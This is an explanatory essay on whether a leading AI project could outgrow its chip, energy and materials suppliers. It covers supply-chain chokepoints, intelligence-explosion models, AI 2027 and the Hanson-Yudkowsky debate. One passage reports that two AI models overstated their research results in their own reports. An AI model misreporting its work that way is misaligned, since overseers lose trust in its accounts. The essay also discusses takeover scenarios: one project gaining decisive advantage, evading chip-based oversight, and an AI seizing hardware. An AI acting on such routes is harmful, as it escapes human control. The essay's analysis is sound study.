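# Dependence of a Leading AI Project on Outside Chips, Energy and Supply Chains

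## What a leading AI project buys from the rest of the world

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy most of what their software runs on, such as chips, memory, building materials and electricity. Many of their suppliers are abroad, and a few have no competitor. AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. If AI comes to do that research without people, one project might improve its models much faster than anyone else. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether dependence on suppliers would slow that project down, and some hope this dependence would let suppliers and governments restrain it.

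A few terms recur in the dispute. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A developer's compute stock is all the AI chips it can use at a given moment, whether it owns or rents them. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, one unit being the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and effective compute is the product of the two:

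effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer that learns to train the same model on half the chips has therefore doubled its effective compute without buying anything.

In this debate, a project outgrows the world when it commands more productive capacity than everyone else combined. This differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a set of technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. A project could in principle have one without the other, since a small actor with a sufficiently powerful weapon might dominate a much larger economy.

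### The supply chain

The US chip designer Nvidia dominates the market for the graphics processors on which most developers train their models, and Broadcom leads in networking chips and custom processors, according to *The myth of AI sovereignty*, an April 2026 opinion piece from the World Economic Forum. AMD is Nvidia's main direct rival. Google designs its own AI chips and owns its data centers, so it comes closest among the leading developers to supplying itself, but it still relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. All of these firms use chip design software, on which the United States and its partners hold a monopoly, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group.

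Factories print the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which shine a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive wafer, repeat it across the wafer, and do this again for each of many layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV lithography machines. Its most advanced model costs about $380 million. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard EUV model at around 65 machines for 2026 and planned to add 30 percent for 2027, which would make about 85. In October, the company warned that its planned supply would still fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). Some customers had already expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026).

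ASML has bottlenecks of its own. It buys from about 5,100 suppliers, but its *Strategic report* for 2025 names Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany as the only source of its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. Zeiss's output limits the number of lithography machines that ASML can build. If Zeiss failed to deliver for a prolonged period, ASML wrote, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." The laser maker Trumpf is about as hard to replace. Analysts call such a step a chokepoint because so few suppliers control it that buyers cannot avoid them.

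A leading-edge fab is a chip factory that uses the newest manufacturing process. TSMC of Taiwan held 75 percent of the world contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 percent for SMIC of China, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). That 75 percent includes older kinds of chips. The market researcher IDC (2026) defines the market more widely, also counting firms that make chips of their own design, and expected TSMC's share to reach 44 percent for the year.

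TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the three firms at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips from 2-nanometer processes to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. But bringing a process to market does not immediately make it an alternative for a large buyer. In the autumn, Samsung still had to raise its yield, the share of chips that come out working, before it could win many advanced orders. SMIC is not in this group, because export controls keep it from getting the best tools. Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity for processes finer than 7 nanometers is more than 11 times the 7-nanometer capacity of SMIC and its partner Huawei.

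An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it and supply data quickly. Three companies sell this memory. SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron of the United States 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier their shares were 64, 15 and 21 percent, so business can shift among the three fairly quickly. Adding a fourth supplier is harder. The Chinese firm CXMT was aiming for mass production in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues consider its ability to deliver unproven. The three established suppliers have moved so much capacity to high-bandwidth memory that ordinary memory has become scarce and expensive too.

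Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, has been in short supply since 2023, according to the market researcher TrendForce in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. TSMC was working toward 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month in early 2026, according to IDC, and plans to expand capacity by more than 60 percent by 2027. Buyers have turned to the packaging contractors SPIL and Amkor and to Intel, so packaging is not a chokepoint in the way that EUV machines are. TrendForce says Intel is preparing a newer packaging method for customers' production in 2027.

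After this stage, the supply chain includes more companies. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, assemble the finished modules into servers, along with circuit boards, cables and the simpler chips that manage power. Those simpler chips come from older production lines, and China's share of such production reached 40 percent in 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues. The servers go into data centers, many of which belong to hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that own very large cloud facilities and rent out capacity on them. Many firms, including Vertiv and Schneider Electric, sell cooling equipment for the data centers.

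Electricity comes from the public grid or from power plants that a developer or its landlord builds beside the data center. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large gas turbines for such plants. Goujon and colleagues attribute delays in getting power in the United States to equipment backlogs, queues for grid connections, and siting and permitting.

The whole supply chain depends on materials. Only a few companies make the ultra-pure silicon for wafers, and the most important plants are American, German and Japanese, according to the World Economic Forum piece. Production of most other critical materials is concentrated in China. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the International Energy Agency examined, and it produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which is used in the cores of optical fiber. A single rack of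 AI processors can need dozens of times more fiber than a conventional server rack. China also dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets for chipmaking tools, so a shortage of materials could affect firms further along the chain.

China's position differs from ASML's because producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium already know how to make germanium and only need to make more of it, whereas only ASML has built a commercial EUV machine. Expanding production can still take a long time. Rare-earth mining projects outside China take about eight years on average, according to the International Energy Agency.

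### Three feedback loops

AI could take over much of the work along this chain, and each part it took over would help produce better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three such feedback loops. The probabilities below are Forethought's rough estimates and do not account for human obstacles such as regulation.

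| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt fabs and print new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All labor for building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build new fabs | About 80% |

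A loop accelerates when doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. If the returns are lower, automation gives a burst of progress that later fades.

Only the software loop can run without new deliveries from outside. If it is strong enough, it produces a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates while the stock of compute stays fixed. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen first in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. It estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before nearing physical limits, compared with about 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production on Earth. The software figure is very uncertain, and the software loop is also the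 least likely of the three to accelerate at all.

The chip technology loop depends on the suppliers. Individual researchers at the chip companies hold much of the knowledge it needs and pass it on from master to apprentice, so an AI developer has little data to train its models to do the work. The developer then needs other companies' fabs to manufacture the improved designs. Forethought therefore expects this loop to spread power to countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

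Chip production draws on the widest range of other industries, including mining, construction and robot manufacturing. Once machines can build and run the factories that make more machines, physical output could also accelerate, in what is called an industrial explosion. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states might play a large part in it because they have strong industrial bases and permissive regulation.

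An industry can close these loops without any single company controlling them. Suppose TSMC's engineers hand their research to an AI developer's models, leading to better chips and then better models, with no human labor needed. The developer would still depend on TSMC, which owns the fabs and can sell to the developer's rivals. To keep the whole gain, the developer would need vertical integration, or ownership of several successive stages of its supply chain.

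### Running, improving and expanding

A leading AI project may need outsiders to keep its present systems running, to keep improving them, or to add to them. People who argue about dependence often treat evidence about one of these needs as though it settled the question for another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and rents much of its computing power from cloud companies including Amazon and Google, can illustrate all three.

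To keep Claude running, Anthropic needs its landlords to keep the buildings open and the power on, and it needs technicians to replace failed parts. A server stops as soon as it loses electricity, while a lack of spare parts takes months or years to have an effect. A halt in ASML's sales would not shut down any existing servers. Anthropic also needs legal permission to offer its models. Goujon and colleagues recount that an export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users within days of launch, although every chip was still in place.

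Improving Claude takes compute for experiments and training runs, but perhaps not more compute every year. One of the main disputes is how far a developer can get on the chips it already has. Chinese developers offer a partial test, since export controls limit their supply. Goujon and colleagues found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023, a smaller gap than the difference in chips would suggest. Yet Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap was mainly due to compute. He said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step), while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. Some Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, use smuggled ones, or train their models on the output of American models, so their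 progress does not show what software research achieves by itself.

To multiply its compute stock, Anthropic needs chips that nobody has made yet, so its expansion depends on the whole supply chain. Chip designers order from TSMC and the memory makers, which order from ASML, which in turn orders from Zeiss. Several of these suppliers already have full order books. If the existing fabs cannot meet demand, new ones will have to be built, which takes years.

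Anthropic's suppliers depend on others in the same three ways. TSMC could keep printing chips for some time with its existing EUV machines, but it relies on ASML to maintain them as well as to supply new ones. According to Nordqvist, servicing and upgrades made up €3.29 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. Goujon and colleagues, writing about a proposed US law that would cut off such servicing for Chinese fabs, expect that machines without it would degrade and eventually fail. If ASML stopped supplying and servicing a fab, the fab's expansion would therefore stop quickly, while its existing output would fall only later.

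Writers disagree about what this dependence means. Some hold that software progress alone could put a project so far ahead, on chips it already has, that it would no longer need its suppliers. Others argue that no project can outgrow the economy it buys from, because its growth depends on inputs and advances from everyone else. A third group thinks a project could become independent by selling AI services and using the proceeds to buy the factories, energy and machines it lacks. Still others regard the dependence as a safeguard, because governments that can withhold chips, power or permission can keep a project answerable to them.

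## The case that software progress removes the dependence

Suppose an AI developer automates its research when it already has a large stock of compute. Its models look for better algorithms, training methods and data, and each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. If these improvements compound fast enough, the developer has AI far beyond human ability within months. Until then it needs electricity and the occasional spare part, but no new processors from TSMC or new machines from ASML. By the time it wants to expand, it is so far ahead that its suppliers would lose too much by refusing it, or cannot stop it from managing without them.

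On this view, the slowness of the supply chain weakens the suppliers' leverage. An embargo on chips stops only future deliveries, which matter little to a developer that can get what it wants from the chips it has. Outsiders might also fail to notice the developer's progress, because its models would improve while its chip count stayed the same. Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or limiting training compute, and Eth and Davidson (2025) warn in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures outdated.

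The argument works only if AI can do the research, the software feedback loop is strong enough without new chips, and the resulting lead is large enough to overcome a supplier's refusal to sell. The models below address the feedback loop. They measure how good the software gets, not whether a developer with very good software could make a factory owner sell to it.

### A research loop on fixed chips

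Eth and Davidson assume that AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and that compute stays constant from then on. The developer could immediately use the chips that trained the model to run many copies of it. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that there would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. As a rough guess, this extra labor might cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two.

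Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes just over one, and an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point.

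Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the research ever done in the field. Software doubles when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same model would.

The speed of the loop follows from this definition. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so each doubling of software requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled in the meantime, which halves the time needed:

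time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. Eth and Davidson's own examples fit the formula: they get 1.35 at r = 0.7 and 0.63 at r = 3. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant, the formula gives these times for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement:

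| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | About 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 6 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | About 3 months |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r with fixed hardware is between 0.5 and 2, the full range of the table. They put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming no one intervenes to prevent it.

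Eth and Davidson's best evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compared growth in the efficiency of image-recognition software with growth in the number of researchers in the field and found an r of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to between 1 and 4 because these studies leave out improvements made after a model's main training run and improvements that let models do new things. They then lowered it because past researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments. The estimate of how much research would slow without those extra chips is probably the most disputed step in the argument.

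Training could also cause delays, since a large run can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that the developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine tenths as long, the runs could take up to twenty months, which would give suppliers and governments an extra year to react.

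### Why steady chip purchases do not change the answer

Eth and Davidson write that an explosion may be even more likely than their analysis implies, because real developers keep buying chips. That does not follow if compute grows at a steady rate. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, effective compute grows fortyfold a year. That is faster than software alone, but the factor is the same every year. In an explosion the factor keeps rising, and multiplying it by a constant four cannot make it rise.

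More chips also allow more experiments, which could speed up software research. In the standard growth equations that these models use, the extra experiments help for a while, but if r is below 1, software progress still settles at a constant rate. If r is above 1, the explosion comes sooner. Only accelerating compute growth, as in the two chip loops that Forethought describes, could produce an explosion that software alone would not.

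If r is above 1 on the chips a developer already has, a supplier that stops deliveries can delay the explosion but does not remove the conditions for it. The supplier has more influence earlier, while the developer is still acquiring the compute it will use to automate research.

### How much progress, and how fast

A software feedback loop could accelerate and still run out before it changed much. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Forethought estimated a probability of about 60 percent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. For the same amounts of progress within four months, it estimated about 40 and 10 percent. A "year of progress" here means the combined gains from better software and more compute in a recent year. Three such years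 separated GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, from ChatGPT.

Forethought got these figures by running a simulation many times with values drawn at random from ranges it considered plausible:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress once AI does all the research | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
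| Doublings in the pace of research when the workforce doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The quantity in the last row, p, makes the simulation project less acceleration than Eth and Davidson's formula. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share a fixed amount of compute, so doubling their number does not double the pace of research. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At the median values that is about 0.97, compared with 0.89 in the simpler formula, so progress barely accelerates. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, and in the median case r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there.

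The initial speed-up therefore accounts for much of the result. If software progress ran eight times faster for a year without accelerating further, that year would produce eight years of software progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so it would count this as four years of overall progress. A developer could gain several years on its rivals even if r were somewhat below 1, as long as the initial boost was large and did not fade too soon.

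The size of that boost is partly guesswork. Forethought imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its sources included a survey of five AI researchers, interviews by another group and a simple economic model. Most of the estimates were between 10 and 28 times, but Forethought chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

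The median for r is also sensitive to the adjustments behind it. Forethought began with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 and doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. It raised the result to about 4 to account for improvements made after training, then cut it to 1.2 to account for the lack of new compute and for returns that worsen over time. Without the initial doubling, the same steps end at about 0.6. Forethought wrote of the whole exercise that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers." It also assumed that nobody would pause the work to check its safety or legality. The results hardly changed when it allowed for the time needed to retrain models.

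### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario built on this idea is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to do AI research. The scenario tracks a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster the company's algorithmic research goes with AI than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments.

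OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to extra programming. OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build training tasks for the skills Agent-3 still lacks, such as "research taste", or judging which experiments are worth running. The scenario then moves from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027.

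The takeoff in AI 2027 is mostly a matter of software, but OpenBrain enters it with a large stock of compute that depended on outside suppliers. It has been building the world's largest data centers since late 2025, and in the spring of 2027 it fills three of them with models that write training data. AI 2027 also treats a high multiplier as temporary. In its example, a hundredfold multiplier halves the cost of training a given model every few days, but only five to ten times before progress levels off.

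### How near automated research is

All of this begins with AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job. Public models do not yet meet that standard, although they are close to it or past it in some parts of the job.

AI models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. The evaluator METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization.

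AI models are weaker at judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is ordinary work for its staff, but the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the group's work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

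In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested more directly whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that it had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their own reports. The test used a single technique. Developers have also released stronger models since then, so the test is better evidence about the summer of 2026 than about 2027.

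But partial automation may already be speeding up research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

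The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts largely because of that assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a speedup that the *AI 2027* scenario put five months later. They all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to fit the METR estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

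These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. As late as August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up they now infer for November. Either AI research has changed abruptly or the new estimate relies too much on one heavily redacted assessment. Anthropic was also still adding chips throughout the period METR studied, so even an accurate estimate would not show how fast its research could go with a fixed stock of compute.

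## The case that no project can outgrow the economy that supplies it

An explosion in AI software could happen inside one company, or across an industry whose members sell to and learn from one another. A single project could outgrow the world only in the first case, which the economist Robin Hanson has long thought unlikely. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), he argued that people who expect dramatic new technologies tend to imagine them needing too little from everyone else. He suspects the idea of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, comes naturally because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used.

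### Hanson's doubts about a local singularity

Hanson thought another acceleration in growth was possible because, by his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before industry, and every fifteen years over the past century. But he doubted that it would happen in one place. He uses "local singularity" to mean a run of sudden advances that lets a small group, such as a large company or a small country, grow big enough to take over everything before anyone can stop it.

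For a project to outgrow the economy that supplies it, progress in some technology would have to depend only on advances in that same technology, and a small team would have to be able to keep producing those advances. Progress in that technology would also have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

Hanson's main evidence is the way modern economies grow. Factories buy parts from far away, and the makers of those parts buy their materials from elsewhere. The gains from specialization far outweigh the cost of all this transport. Innovation also depends on distant progress. For example, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. In the past, when regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly. Hanson grants that technology makes small isolated groups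 more capable, but it also helps small connected groups, which he expects to stay far ahead.

Hanson's objection to one of his examples, factories that could build any product atom by atom, gets weaker as AI improves. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15 percent of GDP, but the machines and buildings behind it made up only about 5 percent, and atomic precision would directly cheapen only that smaller part. To cheapen the rest, someone would also have to automate the whole process, including quality control and error recovery. Hanson concluded that self-contained factories would need AI far beyond anything that existed at the time.

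He also conceded that a high degree of economic self-sufficiency is physically possible. He thought people would not choose it because it would leave them poorer than trade. This prediction is reasonable for people who want to be rich, but a project that wanted control might accept being poorer.

### Why companies buy what they could make

Hanson's argument draws on an old idea in economics. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people divided the steps of making pins and produced about 48,000 a day, while an untrained worker alone might not have made twenty. Smith credited practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the better tools that specialists invent. But a village that needs few pins cannot keep ten pin-makers busy, so the size of the market limits how finely people can divide the work.

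George Stigler applied this to whole firms in 1951. Companies in a young industry often have to make their own equipment because nobody sells it. As the industry grows, a specialist can take over one step for all of them and spread the fixed costs over many customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lithography machine costs $6 billion to design and $200 million to build. A specialist that sells 60 machines spends $300 million per machine, while a chipmaker that designs its own and builds only five spends $1.4 billion per machine.

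In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms do anything for themselves if markets work so well. He answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a contract. Doing the work in-house avoids these costs, but managers of a large organization make more mistakes and lose track of what its resources could do elsewhere. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more activity itself would cost as much as buying it. By this reasoning, an AI developer might well build its own data centers and still buy every chip in them.

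### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson argued about local takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly. Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools for making better tools and keeps them secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

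The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that even a look at modern software would not have helped the team much. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

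In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky accepted much of this argument. Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and power from an electric company, so he could not speed up progress in either. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone in 1950 could have taken over the world with a computer from 2008, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories. A machine that could copy itself from raw materials would be more dangerous, since its owner would no longer need that chain. But he noted that self-copying comes in degrees, so a machine might make 99 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip.

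Yudkowsky worried more about what would happen once digital researchers ran on such machines. At ten thousand times human speed, a fifty-minute lead equals about a year of work. He conceded that the lead would not compound much if a group got most of its research from outside. He and Hanson largely agreed about how dependence slows a project down, but disagreed about how much an advanced AI would depend on others.

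Hanson replied by reposting parts of "Dreams of Autarky". In the comments, he added that a fully automated factory could still import its parts, because different groups might each automate a different step. Yudkowsky pointed out that the typical computer did its hard calculations on its own processors, although sending data elsewhere cost almost nothing. Computing has since moved toward Hanson's picture, with people now sending questions to AI models in distant data centers full of specialized chips.

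In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that expecting a single winner could be self-fulfilling, because companies that believe their rivals want total victory stop trading and sharing. He preferred firms that seek profits and let themselves become interdependent. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on the technology. He argued that with some technologies nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps secrets, while with others, including nanotechnology, a leader can get far ahead if discoveries are hoarded but not if they are shared. He expected AI to advance in such large jumps, or to be so hard to share, that one developer could take over even if everyone had tried to trade. Hanson wanted a much stronger argument before he would believe that AI differed so much from every earlier technology.

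Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable mind can redo other people's work instead of buying it. Two AIs that learn about apples separately will store what they learn in different internal languages, even if they run the same program, so each may find it easier to learn from raw data than to import the other's knowledge. An AI would gain even less from trading with humans. If it thinks thousands of times faster than a person, explaining a problem to that person and checking the answer takes longer than solving it. This applies Coase's reasoning to thought, since the AI does the work itself when getting it from others would take too much effort. Yudkowsky also expected one mind that had read every paper in a field to find connections that a thousand scientists talking to one another would miss.

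Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible designs and then converge on shared standards. He also thought AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge, which a community can build up faster than a loner. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but he considered even that far too little for a takeover.

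Neither man foresaw today's AI very well. Hanson was right that it would need vast amounts of human knowledge, and the transfer of knowledge between AIs that Yudkowsky thought so difficult is now routine. Some Chinese developers, for example, train their models on the output of American ones. But in 1999 Hanson expected specialized programs to collectively outdo humans long before anyone built a general program that could pass for a person, and general models came first. Yudkowsky expected a clever enough AI to need little hardware. He suspected that a midsize computer cluster could support high-grade thinking faster than a human's, and he imagined an AI spreading onto thousands of times as much hardware within minutes by renting or seizing it. A developer whose models fill several data centers depends on TSMC far more than such an AI would.

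### Buying from everyone and sharing with no one

A project can buy chips and power like any other customer while keeping its best algorithms to itself. In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that such a project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a leading country of the industrial era could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. In his model, the leader uses every public innovation as well as its own secret ones, so it can stay ahead even though the rest of the world invents more in total.

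Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that secrecy costs money. Companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more research. A project that sells nothing can buy fewer chips and less of other people's technology, so it falls behind competitors that do sell. To have more compute than everyone else combined, the project would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano thought it would then resemble a coalition of states more than a company.

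Kokotajlo answered that backers can carry a project for years, as DeepMind's parent company was then doing at a loss of roughly a billion dollars a year. But he came to see in the discussion that if AI makes the whole economy grow very fast, investors who could afford the leading project one year may be too poor, relative to everyone else, to afford it a few years later. A government could solve this by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project. A company could solve it by selling the use of its models without revealing how it made them, as the leading developers now do. Christiano's objection is much weaker against such a company.

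The project's starting size matters too. Kokotajlo took his 30 years from the history of large countries, but a company that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for only about one part in 100,000 of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy, even if the latter did not grow.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) later described a different flaw in his argument, which he thought all his critics had missed. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every developer gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, the others need three years to catch up. If public research then speeds up so that everyone gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument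 was wrong, and that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

The correction depends on where progress comes from. If every project makes all its own discoveries and shares none, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, like a car that enters a highway three seconds before an identical one. The lead shrinks when most progress is public. Kokotajlo guessed that if one corporation did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He didn't calculate that figure, but a software explosion inside one company could certainly raise its share. By his original reckoning, even the American lead over Chinese developers, at most fourteen months so far, could be long enough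 for such an advantage, but only if it lasted while progress sped up.

Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones. A corporation with better technology might take over the US government without fighting it, through lobbying and underhanded tactics. Hanson's argument about growth does not rule that out, because such a corporation could still be much smaller than the economy around it.

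### What changes when one organization can know everything

Much of the economic case rests on the limits of human minds. A person needs years to become an expert in optics and will probably never become one in chemistry as well. An AI developer can copy any skill its models have, as many times as its compute allows. That removes most of the advantage Smith's pin-makers gained from practice and sticking to one task. It may also loosen Coase's limit on firm size, if copies of a model can supervise work that would overwhelm human managers. But AI could also make it cheaper to find suppliers and agree on contracts. Coase noted that most inventions lower the costs of both organizing and buying, so whether firms grow depends on which cost falls more.

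Stigler's argument survives in a weaker form. If AI cut the design cost of the imaginary lithography machine by 90 percent, the chipmaker that builds five would pay $320 million each, while the specialist's average would fall to $210 million. Making its own machines would still cost the chipmaker about 50 percent more, but it could now afford to. Cheaper design work helps less when the fixed cost is a factory, because a plant built for one customer may still stand half empty.

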